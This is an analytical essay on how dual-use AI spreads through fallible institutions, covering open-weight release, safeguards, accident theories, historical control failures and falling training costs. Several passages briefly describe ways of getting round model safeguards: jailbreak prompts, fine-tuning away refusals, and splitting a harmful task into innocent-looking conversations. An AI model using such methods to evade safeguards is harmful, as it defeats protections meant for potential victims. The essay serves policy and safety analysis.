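# How dual-use AI spreads through fallible institutions, and why that is a global risk

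## What dual-use AI is and how it reaches its users

Dual-use artificial intelligence (AI) has ordinary civilian uses but can also serve military or other harmful purposes. Most of the concern is about systems that write and examine software or help with laboratory biology, because the same abilities would help someone break into a network or make a weapon. A small number of companies build the most capable systems, called frontier models. Cloud providers, contractors, government agencies, banks, hospitals, armed forces and laboratories then adopt them. Each of these organizations has its own rules about who may do what, and sometimes fails to follow them.

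### Dual use and general purpose

*Addressing the Risks That Civilian AI Poses to International Peace and Security* (Boulanin, Palayer and Ovink, 2025) traces the term "dual-use" to the US Office of Technology Assessment, which used it in the 1990s to point out that the technologies behind weapons of mass destruction also had peaceful uses. Export-control officials still use it narrowly, for technology with both civilian and military uses. Writers on technology and society use it more loosely, for anything made for a good purpose that also has a harmful use its makers did not intend. The looser sense is needed for AI because the people who misuse it include civilians, such as criminals who extort money from hospitals. Civilian drones fit both definitions. Farmers and photographers buy drones that can navigate by themselves and follow a moving person, and armies and armed groups have used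 those features in war, even where the manufacturers objected.

Boulanin and colleagues acknowledge that nearly everything is dual-use by that test, including machetes and cars. They argue that AI differs because it lowers the skill needed for some sophisticated kinds of harm and lets a malicious actor work on a much larger scale. They add that it might also introduce new ways of doing harm, citing an experiment in which researchers used a generative system to design toxic molecules. Whether a tool is dual-use therefore matters less than how much it adds to what its user could already do.

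A general-purpose technology has uses across most of an economy and changes how other work gets done. Electricity is the usual example. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) groups AI with the steam engine and the internet as technologies of this kind. A technology can be dual-use or general-purpose without being both. A centrifuge that enriches uranium is dual-use, but few businesses need one, so a government can license the buyers one by one. AI is both dual-use and general-purpose. Almost every kind of organisation has a legitimate use for it, so a list of approved buyers would soon include nearly everybody.

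### One skill for defenders and attackers

The dual-use problem is clearest in software. A vulnerability is a flaw in a program that lets an outsider make it do something its owner did not intend, such as hand over another customer's records. To find one, a person or a model reads the code, guesses where the program mishandles unexpected input, and tests the guess by running the program on such input. Defenders and attackers do identical work up to this point. The defender then writes a fix and gets it installed, while the attacker writes an exploit, which is code that uses the flaw to get in. Defenders often need a working exploit too, to prove that the flaw is real or that the fix works. It is therefore hard to see how anyone could train a model to find flaws only for defenders.

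A developer can try to judge a user's purpose from the request, though the request may reveal little. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes users who break a harmful task into innocent-looking questions and put them in separate conversations. It also gives the example of a request to explain the weak points in national plans against biological attack, which a health official and an attacker might word in the same way. But stricter policing can shut out researchers who test models for safety. The report concludes from its reading of the research that it remains uncertain whether defenders or attackers gain more from such tools overall.

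### Weights, access and safeguards

A trained model's weights are the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) explains that training sets these numbers using a great many examples. Anyone with a copy of the weights, the software to run them and enough computing power can use the model. They can also change it by fine-tuning, which means training it further on a smaller set of new examples. Fine-tuning takes far less money and skill than building a model from scratch.

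Under hosted access, the weights stay on the computers of the developer or a cloud company, and users send requests through an app or through an API, which lets their own software send requests. Bengio and colleagues use "hosted access" only for apps and list APIs separately. The term covers both here because in either case the provider can monitor requests and cut off access. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download. People often call such models "open source", but this is usually wrong because most developers withhold the training data and training code.

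Safeguards, the measures meant to stop harmful use, can be built into a model's weights or placed around the model. To build them into the weights, the developer trains the model to refuse certain requests, or removes hazardous material from the training data so that the model never learns it. Safeguards around the model include filters on questions and answers, monitoring for suspicious patterns of use, and checks on who holds an account. A hosted model can have both kinds, but a downloaded model comes only with those in its weights, and fine-tuning can strip out the refusals. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that one person who has done this can pass the altered copy to any number of others. Removing hazardous material from the training data is harder to undo. Bengio and colleagues report that it withstands harmful fine-tuning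 much better than defences added later, though it weakens some useful abilities.

Safeguards on hosted models can also fail. Users keep finding "jailbreaks", prompts that get a model to answer requests it would normally refuse. NTIA notes that customers can sometimes bypass a closed model's protections by fine-tuning it through an API.

### What a developer can take back

A developer that hosts its model can close an account, and it can tighten a filter or withdraw the model for every user. It cannot recall what the model has already produced, such as exploit code that a user has saved.

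After an open-weight release, the developer loses most of its remaining control over the model. Sites such as Hugging Face, where many people download models, can remove a listing, which will stop many casual users, but determined ones will have kept a copy or will get one through file-sharing networks. A corrected version helps only the people who choose to install it, and licence terms that forbid harmful uses are hard to enforce against users the developer cannot see. Tse and colleagues describe open release as irreversible, whereas a developer that keeps a model closed can still open it later. Their view is somewhat more credible because one of the two organisations behind their framework, the Chinese company Z.AI, releases open models itself.

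A little control remains. Running or fine-tuning the largest models takes expertise and expensive hardware, so Tse and colleagues expect the misuse of frontier open-weight models to be concentrated among well-resourced actors. NTIA observes that large, heavily used models are also more likely to run in commercial data centres, whose operators can be served with a legal order. How long this protection lasts for a given capability depends on how fast the cost of running it falls.

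There are still good reasons to release weights. Outside researchers can examine the model, a hospital can keep patient records on its own premises, speakers of a neglected language can adapt the model to it, and network defenders can run it without depending on a distant supplier. Bengio and colleagues judge that these benefits may outweigh the added risk for models "not capable enough to be dangerous". Tse and colleagues cite that judgement but omit the condition, even though their document is about frontier models, which might be capable enough to be dangerous.

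### Diffusion and proliferation

Diffusion is the spread of a technology into wider use, whatever its users want it for. Proliferation is the part of diffusion that puts a dangerous capability within reach of people who may misuse it. Suppose a developer posts a model that summarises medical notes well and can also plan a network intrusion. A clinic and an extortion gang both download it. The release is both diffusion and proliferation. A price cut or a clear tutorial works the same way. Proliferation has happened once the capability is within the gang's reach, even if the gang never uses it.

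Measures against proliferation tend to slow diffusion too, unless someone can tell harmful users from legitimate ones. A host can try to do this by checking identities and monitoring behaviour, but nobody can once a model has been publicly downloaded. Slower diffusion also harms particular groups. Defenders lose time while they wait for access. The United Nations panel says that adoption in the global South lags far behind the North, and that most member states depend on systems they can neither build nor inspect. A government in that position may well see a call for non-proliferation as a proposal to exclude it.

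### The comparison with nuclear technology

The word "proliferation" comes from nuclear arms control, and it often invites a comparison with nuclear technology. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (Makrehchi, 2025) bases that comparison on consequences rather than physics: both technologies have peaceful and destructive uses, and both could fail catastrophically and irreversibly. The main difference, according to the paper, is that nuclear fission needs rare materials and complex infrastructure, whereas AI models spread cheaply once their weights are out.

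Makrehchi makes this point only briefly, but the details support it. Natural uranium contains very little of the isotope that a bomb needs, so a bomb-maker who starts from uranium has to enrich it in an industrial centrifuge plant, which is slow to build and difficult to hide. The product is a physical stock that inspectors can weigh and check against the plant's books. A stolen kilogram leaves a shortfall, and if the police recover it, the thief no longer has it. Copying a file of model weights, by contrast, costs almost nothing and leaves the original in place, so a theft may leave no gap for anyone to notice, and deleting one copy does not affect the others.

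The comparison with enriched uranium works better for training a model than for copying one. Only a handful of actors have the computing resources to train a frontier model, according to the United Nations panel, and a small number of countries control critical inputs to the supply of chips. The production of AI therefore has a physical bottleneck. Makrehchi concludes that treaty-like approaches may be too slow for AI. That seems right for the copying of finished models, but it is less obvious for training, since inspectors could probably visit the few companies with very large data centres. Once a model has been trained, however, it does not stay scarce and countable as enriched uranium does.

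A model might supply instructions for making a biological weapon, but somebody still has to obtain the DNA, the equipment and a place to work. An attack on a computer network has no equivalent barrier.

### The chain of institutions

A dangerous capability passes through or encounters a series of organisations between the people who build it and the people it could hurt. Each organisation has some control that could stop misuse.

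| Link | Main control | What "fallible" means there |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Security around the weights; safeguards in and around the model | Staff leave a copy exposed, or ship refusals that users can talk their way past |
| Supplier and tester | Contract terms; containment, meaning the barriers that keep a model under test away from outside systems | A contractor keeps looser security than its client, or a tester sets up a barrier wrongly |
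| Access decision | Identity checks; staged release, in which selected users get the model before the public or instead of it | Managers release too early under commercial pressure, or approve an applicant who lied |
| Adopting organisation | Limits on what the model can reach; human review; repair of flawed software | Staff grant wide permissions for convenience and put off repairs |
| Physical supplier or armed force | Screening of orders for synthetic DNA; human authority over the use of weapons | A supplier misses a disguised order, or an officer approves a machine's recommendation without examining it |
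| Wider society | Resilience, the ability to resist, absorb and recover from harm | Agencies notice late, or have never practised the response |

An institution is fallible if its controls fail at some rate, through error, haste, weak incentives or someone's deceit, even when its aims are good. Organisational theorists disagree about how far good management can reduce that rate. Small and medium-sized companies told Boulanin and colleagues that dual-use concerns were rarely a top priority, and that they felt much less equipped than the major AI companies to deal with them. An attacker can get help from such a company without anyone there intending to provide it.

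Few routes to harm involve all six links. A thief who copies the weights bypasses the access decision, and an open-weight release leaves the developer unable to see who uses the model. The later links matter more in those cases, but evidence for them is limited. Bengio and colleagues describe resilience as an extra layer for when technical safeguards fail, including DNA screening and plans for responding to cyberattacks. They find little concrete evidence on how well most of these measures work against harms involving AI.

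The worst outcome at the end of the chain is a global catastrophe, meaning severe damage to human welfare across much of the world. A pandemic that killed very large numbers of people on several continents would qualify, and so would a large nuclear war. Human extinction would qualify too, but the definition does not require it. An attack that closed every hospital in one country would not qualify. The definition is imprecise, and people can reasonably disagree about how severe the damage must be.

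How widely a tool spreads does not determine how much harm it does. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats the misuse of open-weight models as a shared international concern because the risks cross borders and nobody can reverse a release. That is a good reason for governments to cooperate. But if criminals in a hundred countries committed fraud with the same downloaded model, the worldwide crime problem would still fall well short of a catastrophe unless the separate harms added up or set off something larger.

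## Why organisations lose control of dangerous technology

Since 1979, when much of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, sociologists have argued about how often careful organisations fail. Some think any organisation will eventually lose control of certain technologies. Others have studied organisations that run dangerous equipment for years with very few disasters, and think other organisations could learn from them.

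### Normal accidents

The pessimistic account comes from Charles Perrow, a Yale sociologist who wrote a position paper on Three Mile Island and then the book *Normal Accidents* (1984). His later encyclopedia entry, *Accidents, Normal*, sorts technologies by two properties. A system has complex interactions when its parts can affect one another in ways its designers did not foresee and its operators cannot quickly understand. It is tightly coupled when its steps follow one another fast and in a fixed order, with little slack, so that a failure spreads before anyone can stop it. Nuclear plants have both properties, while a dam is tightly coupled but simple. A university is complex but loosely coupled, because a substitute can cover for an absent teacher and a dean can take back a bad decision.

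In a system with both, Perrow expects two or more small failures to combine sooner or later to defeat the safeguards. He calls this a normal accident, meaning that the design makes it unavoidable in the long run, although it may be very rare. Four things failed at Three Mile Island. Three had failed before, and the fourth was a newly installed safety device. The operators could easily have handled any one of these failures alone. Together, the failures produced correct but misleading instrument readings, and the operators made matters worse by following their training.

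Perrow argues that better management cannot fully solve this, because tight coupling and complexity call for opposite ways of making decisions. Tight coupling favours central command, since someone with a view of the whole plant must act at once. Complexity favours leaving decisions to the people on the spot, since only they are likely to make sense of an odd combination of faults. He concludes that society should abandon the systems with the greatest potential for catastrophe, shrink them, or redesign them to be simpler and less tightly coupled.

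Perrow excludes Bhopal, Chernobyl and the Exxon Valdez oil spill from his theory of normal accidents because he finds large, avoidable mistakes behind all of them. He also changed his mind about Fukushima. Perrow (2011), in *Fukushima and the inevitability of accidents*, gave it as an example of the cascading disaster that normal accidents produce. Perrow (2012), in *Getting to Catastrophe*, denied that it was a normal accident, since the operating company had by then admitted to ignoring warnings about earthquakes and tsunamis. He wrote there that in a normal accident everyone tries very hard to play safe. That condition makes the theory hard to test. Three Mile Island might not meet it either, because Perrow remarks in an encyclopedia entry that the company's staff did not appear to have tried very hard.

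### Organisations with good records

In the 1980s, researchers at Berkeley studied hazardous organisations that rarely failed, including those running air traffic control, aircraft carriers and electricity grids. Karlene Roberts, one of the researchers, proposed counting the times an organisation could have failed catastrophically but did not. If the count was in the tens of thousands, she called it a high-reliability organisation.

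The group credited these records to leaders who valued safety as much as performance, backup equipment and staff, a shared culture of reliability, and careful study of accidents and near misses. *High reliability organizations* (2019) also lists constant training and rehearsing imagined failures. The theory predicts that an organisation with these habits can run even a complex, tightly coupled technology with very few accidents.

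Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011) reply in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* that the Berkeley group had picked organisations with relatively easy jobs. Air traffic controllers divide the sky into sectors and keep aircraft well apart, which leaves time to correct a mistake. In peacetime, a carrier can delay a landing or divert the aircraft, and its main purpose is to launch and recover aircraft safely, whereas most companies have something to sell. Todd La Porte and Paula Consolini, two of the Berkeley researchers, wrote that people in these organisations "know almost everything technical about what they are doing". If so, the good safety records come from systems that Perrow would not have expected to fail often.

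Dulac and colleagues criticise Perrow nearly as strongly. They say he considers only one engineering remedy, redundancy, meaning spare or duplicate safeguards. Engineers can also remove a hazard, or separate parts that do not need to interact. They can even limit the damage from accidents they did not foresee, for example by putting lifeboats on a ship. The criticism is a little unfair, because Perrow does recommend redesign, but it weakens his case for abandoning technologies that engineers could simplify.

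### Sagan's test on nuclear weapons

Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, used formerly classified archives to test the two theories on the American nuclear arsenal in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). The case should have favoured high-reliability theory, because the US armed forces were highly professional, answered to civilians, and had strong reasons to fear an accident.

Sagan, in *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, doubts each of the main high-reliability methods. Redundancy, for example, can make a system harder to understand. In the late 1950s the United States began building a missile-warning radar at Thule in Greenland. If the link to it went dead, commanders would not know whether the line had failed or a Soviet attack had begun, so the air defence command put bomb sensors at the base. The Strategic Air Command wanted its own check and kept a B-52 bomber armed with thermonuclear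 weapons circling overhead. Nobody at headquarters seems to have imagined that the bomber might crash and a weapon go off, which would have looked like confirmation of a Soviet attack. A B-52 crashed near Thule in January 1968, without a nuclear explosion. Civilian officials then cancelled the airborne alert, but the Strategic Air Command went on planning to fly armed bombers over the base in future crises.

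Organisations can also fail to learn from their mistakes. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, officers at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana rigged their missiles so that they could launch them on their own. This seriously breached the safety rules, and during the later investigation someone altered the evidence to hide the breach from higher command. Sagan thinks such behaviour is predictable, because leaders find it easier to blame an operator than to change a procedure, and operators who know this will not report their mistakes. A strong shared culture may make things worse, because people protect the organisation's reputation and discount outsiders. Sagan adds conflicts of interest among the people who run a system to Perrow's explanation, which blames the system's design.

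Sagan counts near-accidents as evidence against high-reliability theory, but no American weapon has ever caused an accidental nuclear explosion, and a defender of the theory could count the same events as occasions on which the last safeguard held. The altered evidence at Malmstrom is stronger evidence against the theory, which depends on organisations learning from their errors. Milan's *Sagan on the always/never dilemma with nuclear weapons* reproduces Sagan's own verdict that the commands had less success than people knew at the time, but more than anyone should reasonably have expected.

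### Normalisation of deviance

The sociologist Diane Vaughan described a slower way of losing control in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). The space shuttle Challenger broke up in January 1986 after rubber seals in one of its booster rockets failed on a cold morning. Engineers had found such seals damaged by hot gas after a flight in 1981, although the design was supposed to prevent this. They studied the damage, found a reason to think the safety margin was still adequate, and recorded the damage as an acceptable risk. When they found more damage after later flights, they compared it with what they had already accepted. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance, in which each departure from the standard is justified and then becomes the standard for judging the next one.

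Vaughan found that managers had followed their rules for assessing risk, and that those rules led them to endanger lives unknowingly. On the night before the Challenger launch, engineers at the company that made the boosters argued against flying in the cold. They could not support the warning with the kind of data that NASA normally required, and their managers overruled them.

Dulac and colleagues use the space shuttle to illustrate how far exceptions can spread. The shuttle had somewhat more than 4,000 components whose failure could destroy it, including those with a backup. At any time, NASA had over 3,000 waivers in force allowing flights despite a remaining potential problem. Foam had been coming off the external tank for two decades before it caused the loss of Columbia in 2003.

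The theories predict different things about the same workplace. Suppose a ventilation alarm in a containment laboratory goes off every week for no clear reason. Perrow would worry about what else the ventilation connects to, and would expect a second alarm to add to the confusion. A high-reliability theorist would expect staff who follow up every alarm to find the fault. Sagan would expect some of the alarms never to be reported to the director. Vaughan would expect staff to investigate properly, document an exception, and within a year consider the alarm normal. An investigator could partly tell these explanations apart after an accident. Vaughan's account predicts a long record of warnings that staff had accepted, while a normal accident in Perrow's strict sense should leave few warnings that anyone could have understood.

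### Three layers and one shared fault

Most organisations respond to these dangers by adding safeguards. Suppose a developer puts three safeguards between a malicious user and a dangerous answer: training that makes the model refuse, a filter on its output, and a team that reviews suspicious accounts in time to block them. Each fails to stop 10% of attempts. If the failures are independent, all three fail on 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1% of attempts.

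A single fault could also defeat all three safeguards, which is called a common-cause failure. For example, a clerk might wrongly list the user as an internal tester, which unlocks a version of the model without refusals and switches off the filter and the review. If such a fault has a 1% chance of occurring, the chance that the attempt succeeds rises from 0.1% to 0.01 + (0.99 × 0.001), or about 1.1%. A fourth independent safeguard of the same quality would reduce this only to about 1.01%. Halving the chance of the shared fault instead would reduce it to about 0.6%.

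These figures are invented, and they suit accidents, such as a pump failing, better than attacks. An attacker looks for the shared fault and can keep using it until somebody notices.

According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Fukushima* (2011), severe reactor accidents have happened much more often than risk models predicted, and the models account poorly for a single event, such as a tsunami, that disables several safety systems.

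Sometimes a safeguard causes the accident. Dulac and colleagues cite the Fermi demonstration reactor in Michigan, where in 1966 a piece of zirconium installed for safety broke off and stopped the flow of coolant, and part of the core melted. Sagan argued in 2004 that adding guards can also reduce security, because the guards may share a weakness, the guards may leave the work to one another, or the organisation may feel safer and take more risks. In *How a System Backfires*, Ghaffarzadegan simulated adding guards to a simple security force, and the results supported two of these three mechanisms. A simulation can show that such an effect is possible, but not how common it is.

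### Khan and the centrifuge designs

Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, took a job in Amsterdam in 1972 with FDO, an engineering contractor to the Dutch partner in URENCO. URENCO is a British, Dutch and German consortium that enriches uranium in centrifuges. The main security controls on staff were a background check and rules about which areas and documents each employee could see. Khan had clearance only for less sensitive work. But he was a good linguist, and in late 1974 FDO sent him to the plant at Almelo for about two weeks to help translate German centrifuge designs into Dutch.

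Khan's colleague Frits Veerman grew suspicious and reported him. In October 1975, after the Dutch authorities became concerned, Khan's employer moved him away from centrifuge work. That December he left for Pakistan with his notes and did not return to the job. Ruud Lubbers, who was economics minister at the time, said in 2005 that the CIA had asked the Dutch to let Khan go so that it could watch him. If that is true, at least one agency knowingly took the risk of leaving him free.

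The public learned of the affair in March 1979, a little over three years after Khan left. By then Pakistan was enriching uranium. It tested nuclear weapons in 1998, and Khan's network sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea before it was exposed in 2003 and 2004. The centrifuge designs saved Pakistan a lot of time, though it still had to buy parts abroad and learn to make the machines work.

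Perrow's theory explains little here, since no complex interaction took place. The firm had a rule about access but did not enforce it, because a man with the wrong clearance was useful.

### EternalBlue, WannaCry and NotPetya

EternalBlue was an exploit that the US National Security Agency (NSA) kept for its own spying. It used a flaw in Microsoft Windows' network file sharing that let an intruder run code on another computer without a password. The NSA relied on secrecy to keep control of it. Former officials told the *Washington Post* that the agency had used the exploit for more than five years without telling Microsoft about the flaw.

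A group called the Shadow Brokers began publishing NSA tools in August 2016. The public still doesn't know how the group got them, so nobody outside the government can say how long the loss went unnoticed. The NSA eventually warned Microsoft, which released a patch on 14 March 2017. The Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue, one of the tools, on 14 April.

The WannaCry attack began 28 days later. The attackers locked files on more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries and demanded payment. *A polycrisis threat model for AI* (Bales, 2025) cites a government figure of £92 million for the cost to Britain's National Health Service. The United States and Britain blamed North Korea. NotPetya followed on 27 June. Russian military hackers planted it in an update to Ukrainian accounting software, and it spread inside company networks around the world using EternalBlue and other methods. The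 White House put the damage at about $10 billion.

A patch had been available for 59 days when WannaCry struck and for 105 days when NotPetya did. Many victims could have installed it, so the NSA's loss of the exploit explains only part of the harm. But secrecy was a weak control for something so easy to copy. Once the exploit was public, the NSA could not recover it, and two hostile states could use it within three months.

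### The drains at Pirbright

The Institute for Animal Health, a public laboratory, and Merial, a vaccine manufacturer, both worked with live foot-and-mouth virus at Pirbright in southern England. Each treated its waste water with chemicals before sending it through underground pipes to a shared plant, where a final treatment was supposed to kill any remaining virus.

The drains were old, and investigators later found cracks, tree roots and unsealed manholes. The two organisations shared responsibility for maintaining them. They had talked with the agriculture ministry for several years about replacing the drains, but had not found the money. The ministry also licensed the site and paid for some of the institute's work.

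The Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace safety regulator, concluded that the virus had probably leaked from the pipes after heavy rain in the second half of July 2007, and that construction lorries had carried contaminated mud past nearby farms. Officials confirmed the disease in cattle on 3 August, roughly one to three weeks after the escape. The outbreak infected animals on eight farms and cost government and farmers around £150 million. Foot-and-mouth disease very rarely affects people, so the harm was economic.

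Pirbright comes closer than the other two cases to a normal accident, since the outbreak required a combination of surviving virus, a leaking pipe, bad weather and building work. Perrow would probably still exclude it, because everyone concerned knew the pipes were in poor condition and had become used to it, much as Vaughan describes.

### Applying this to AI developers

Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023) use this literature in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* to argue that AI companies should expect accidents. They accept Perrow's claim that accidents are inevitable in complex systems, and they think AI is in a worse position than nuclear power. Reactor engineers have well-established theory and components they can test to extremes, whereas AI developers cannot fully explain how their models work, and models can gain unpredicted abilities during training. In one of the paper's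 examples, OpenAI researchers tidying up code accidentally reversed the sign of the reward, the score that training pushes a model to increase. The training was meant to make the model more helpful, but overnight the model learned to write hateful and sexually explicit text before anyone stopped it.

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* draws its remedies largely from high-reliability theory. It recommends that companies study near misses, appoint a chief risk officer, and set up an internal audit team that reports to the board. It also calls for outside testers to attack the models, and for positive evidence of safety before training starts. Finally, it recommends several layers of defence with different weaknesses, so that one can catch what another misses. That would help with shared faults as long as the layers really are different. Three filters built on the same underlying model might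 all miss the same disguised request.

The paper draws on both theories but does not settle the dispute between them. If high reliability depends on near-complete technical knowledge, as La Porte and Consolini's description suggests, then a company that does not understand its own product is unlikely to achieve it. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that high-reliability practices are no panacea and that AI companies will have to go beyond them. They also advise organisations to focus on preventing accidents from becoming catastrophes, which seems wise whichever theory is right.

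Their reading of Challenger is less convincing. They present it as negligence in the absence of competitive pressure, because the space race had largely faded by 1986. But according to Dulac and colleagues, NASA was under strong pressure to justify its budget, and more flights brought more funding. An AI company with no close rival could face similar pressure from its investors. Vaughan's findings also cast doubt on negligence as the explanation. Telling staff to follow procedures does little good if they already do and the procedures are wrong.

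The reasons to expect accidents at AI companies come from analogies with reactors, rockets and laboratories, so they can't be used to estimate how often such accidents would happen.

### Are the famous failures typical?

Khan, EternalBlue and Pirbright are well known because control failed, so a list of such cases cannot show how often organisations fail. Perrow criticises accident investigators for also looking only at failures. If they find conditions A and B after an accident, they blame A and B without visiting the plants that had both conditions and no accident.

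Organisations have often kept control of dangerous technology. As far as is publicly known, no nuclear weapon has ever detonated by accident or without authorisation. Two laboratories, one in the United States and one in Russia, officially hold the smallpox virus, and neither is known to have caused an outbreak since taking on that role. Control of the virus has not been perfect, however. In 2014 staff found forgotten vials of it in a storeroom on a government research campus in Maryland. Hundreds of other chemical plants have had the potential for a disaster like the 1984 gas leak in Bhopal, which killed thousands of people, but none has had one.

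Some of that record is luck. Perrow reports that the US government calculated that 17 chemical releases in the country over 20 years had Bhopal's catastrophic potential. Other conditions for a disaster were missing, such as wind in the right direction or a crowded neighbourhood with no warning. Counting only disasters would make those plants look safe, even though they lost control of chemicals 17 times.

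A clean record can also be too short to prove much. If an event has not happened in *n* independent years, its yearly rate could still be as high as about 3 divided by *n*, at the usual 95% confidence level. Nuclear weapons have existed for 81 years without an accidental detonation, so that record alone is compatible with a risk of up to about 3.7% a year. The true figure may be far lower, but showing that would take other evidence.

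A fair base rate would start from a list of organisations that held similar technology, chosen regardless of what happened to them. It would also need a measure of exposure, such as the number of people with access multiplied by the years they had it. Roberts's count of possible failures is too loose a measure. Dulac and colleagues point out that a hazardous activity could in principle fail every second, so an organisation with daily accidents might still qualify as highly reliable. They prefer to compare accident rates for a given activity over a common period, and add that aircraft carrier landings, often cited as an example of high reliability, have a relatively high accident rate.

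The count would also have to separate thefts from accidents, because only thieves pick out the weakest organisation. It would need to apply the same definition of failure to every organisation and count near misses separately from losses. Recent years need particular caution because some losses take years to become public. For example, a list compiled from public sources in 1978 would have put URENCO among the organisations that had kept control.

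## How a restricted capability becomes cheap and widely available

A dangerous capability can spread even when no organisation loses control of it. Khan's theft saved Pakistan time, but any other country that wanted a bomb still had to pay for an enrichment plant. In AI, the cost of building a model with a given capability keeps falling. Even if a company guards its model perfectly, another company will probably build one as good for less money within months or a few years.

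### The best model and last year's model

OpenAI's GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in computing to train in 2020, and GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million in 2023. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) gives these figures and cites a 2022 claim by the company Mosaic that it could match GPT-3 for a tenth of the price. If Mosaic was right, training a model of GPT-3's quality became about ten times cheaper in two years, even as the cost of training the best model rose about twentyfold in three.

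These trends are compatible because developers keep learning to get more performance from each dollar. A company that wants the best model spends the savings and additional money on a larger training run to keep up with its rivals, while one that only wants GPT-3's abilities can keep the savings.

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the policy researcher Helen Toner distinguishes "frontier targets" from "fixed-capability targets". The ability to help a novice hack a power grid is a fixed capability. Once a model is good enough for that, it stays useful to an intruder even after better models appear, unless someone has improved the grid's defences. A rule that covers only the largest training runs would apply to the first such model and miss the cheaper ones that follow.

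### Algorithms, chips and two effects

The saving comes partly from better algorithms, which need fewer computing operations to reach the same result. In image recognition, the number of operations needed for a given accuracy halved every nine months between 2012 and 2022, or fell by a factor of about 2.5 a year, according to research that Pilz and colleagues cite. Chips also improved, so the computing power that a dollar buys doubled about every two years, or grew by a factor of 1.4 a year. Together, these two gains would cut the cost of training by a factor of about 3.6 a year. Actual prices fell at close to that rate. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, which is a fall by a factor of about 3.8 a year.

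Pilz and colleagues build a simple model from these two causes. Chips turn an investment of *i* dollars into computing operations, and algorithms turn those operations into performance *p*, so *p* = *f*(*i*), where *f* improves over time. As it improves, the investment needed to reach a given level of performance falls, which they call the access effect. The same investment also yields higher performance, which they call the performance effect.

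They illustrate this with an unnamed "Capability X" and three developers: a large investor, a medium-sized company and an individual. At first none of them can train a model that has it. As *f* improves, the large investor can do so first, then the company, and eventually the individual. The same improvements help everyone, so by then the large investor can train a more powerful model. The large investor therefore tends to discover dangerous capabilities first, and has some time to warn people or build defences before others catch up.

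The model allows for exceptions. If performance reaches a ceiling, as it did long ago for recognising handwritten digits, the leader cannot improve further and the others catch up. Some dangerous capabilities might also appear first in small specialised models. Pilz and colleagues mention AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes and needed about a thousandth of GPT-3's training computation. A lead also does not always help with defence, since even an excellent protein model may fail to find a cure for a toxin designed with a weaker one.

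### How long a new entrant has to wait

Suppose a capability first costs *C*₀ to train, and the cost falls by a factor of *g* every year. After *t* years it costs *C*₀/*g*ᵗ. An entrant with a budget of *B* can afford it once that figure has fallen to *B*, so:

*t* = ln(*C*₀/*B*) / ln(*g*)

The table applies the formula to a capability that first cost $100 million.

| Entrant's budget | Wait at *g* = 3 | Wait at *g* = 6 | Wait at *g* = 60 |
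|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 2.1 years | 1.3 years | 0.6 years |
| $1 million | 4.2 years | 2.6 years | 1.1 years |
| $100,000 | 6.3 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |

A government could replace a good deal of old software in six years, but not much in twenty months. Unfortunately, estimates of *g* differ at least as much as the columns do.

These estimates differ partly because researchers measure different things. Hernandez and Brown, whom Pilz and colleagues cite, counted only improvements in algorithms and tracked a fixed level of image-recognition performance from 2012 to 2019. Their result implies a factor of about 1.7 a year, well below the 2.5 that later researchers found with data up to 2022. Mosaic's claim about GPT-3 implies about 3.2, but it includes improvements in chips as well as algorithms, and Mosaic had a commercial interest in making it.

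The estimated saving in computation depends even more on which earlier model is the starting point. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, scores models on a general index of capability. Kimi K2.5, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in January 2026, scored 148. GPT-5 and Grok 4, two American models from the previous summer, scored 150 and 147. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5 used about one eleventh of GPT-5's training computation and about one eighty-sixth of Grok 4's, but it labels its estimates for both American models speculative. Even if they are right, a very large saving may only mean that the first developer used more computation than it needed. Later developers can also save money by distillation, which means training on another model's outputs.

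Some estimates measure the price of using a model instead of the cost of training it. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026, compares these prices. On tasks that both models always solved, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task, and Z.AI's GLM-5.2, released four months later, cost $6.12. If prices kept falling at that rate for a year, *g* would be about 15. Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task, and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, released five months later, cost $0.28. The same calculation then gives a *g* of about 9,000, which is not credible. These are advertised prices, so they depend on each company's profit margin as well as its technology.

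The cost of a new capability also depends on whether the base model is counted. The security site noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) quotes Z.AI's statement that it made GLM-5.3 entirely by "post-training" GLM-5.2, meaning further training of a finished base model. Japan's AI Safety Institute found that this more than doubled the model's ability to develop attack code, according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). Z.AI only had to pay for the post-training to add this capability, while a developer without a base model would have had to pay for that as well.

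### When somebody releases the weights

The formula applies if everyone who wants a capability has to train a model for it. Pilz and colleagues start with this assumption but drop it because a large developer can publish its weights. A group with $100,000 might have to wait six years to train the model itself, but it can download one as soon as any richer developer releases it. The wait then depends mainly on when a company with enough money decides to publish, and hardly at all on the group's budget or the value of *g*. Companies can also change their decisions about publishing. Ding and Anderson reported for Bloomberg in November 2026 that Alibaba had withheld the weights of its newest flagship model, and that Tencent and Moonshot had reduced their models' offensive abilities.

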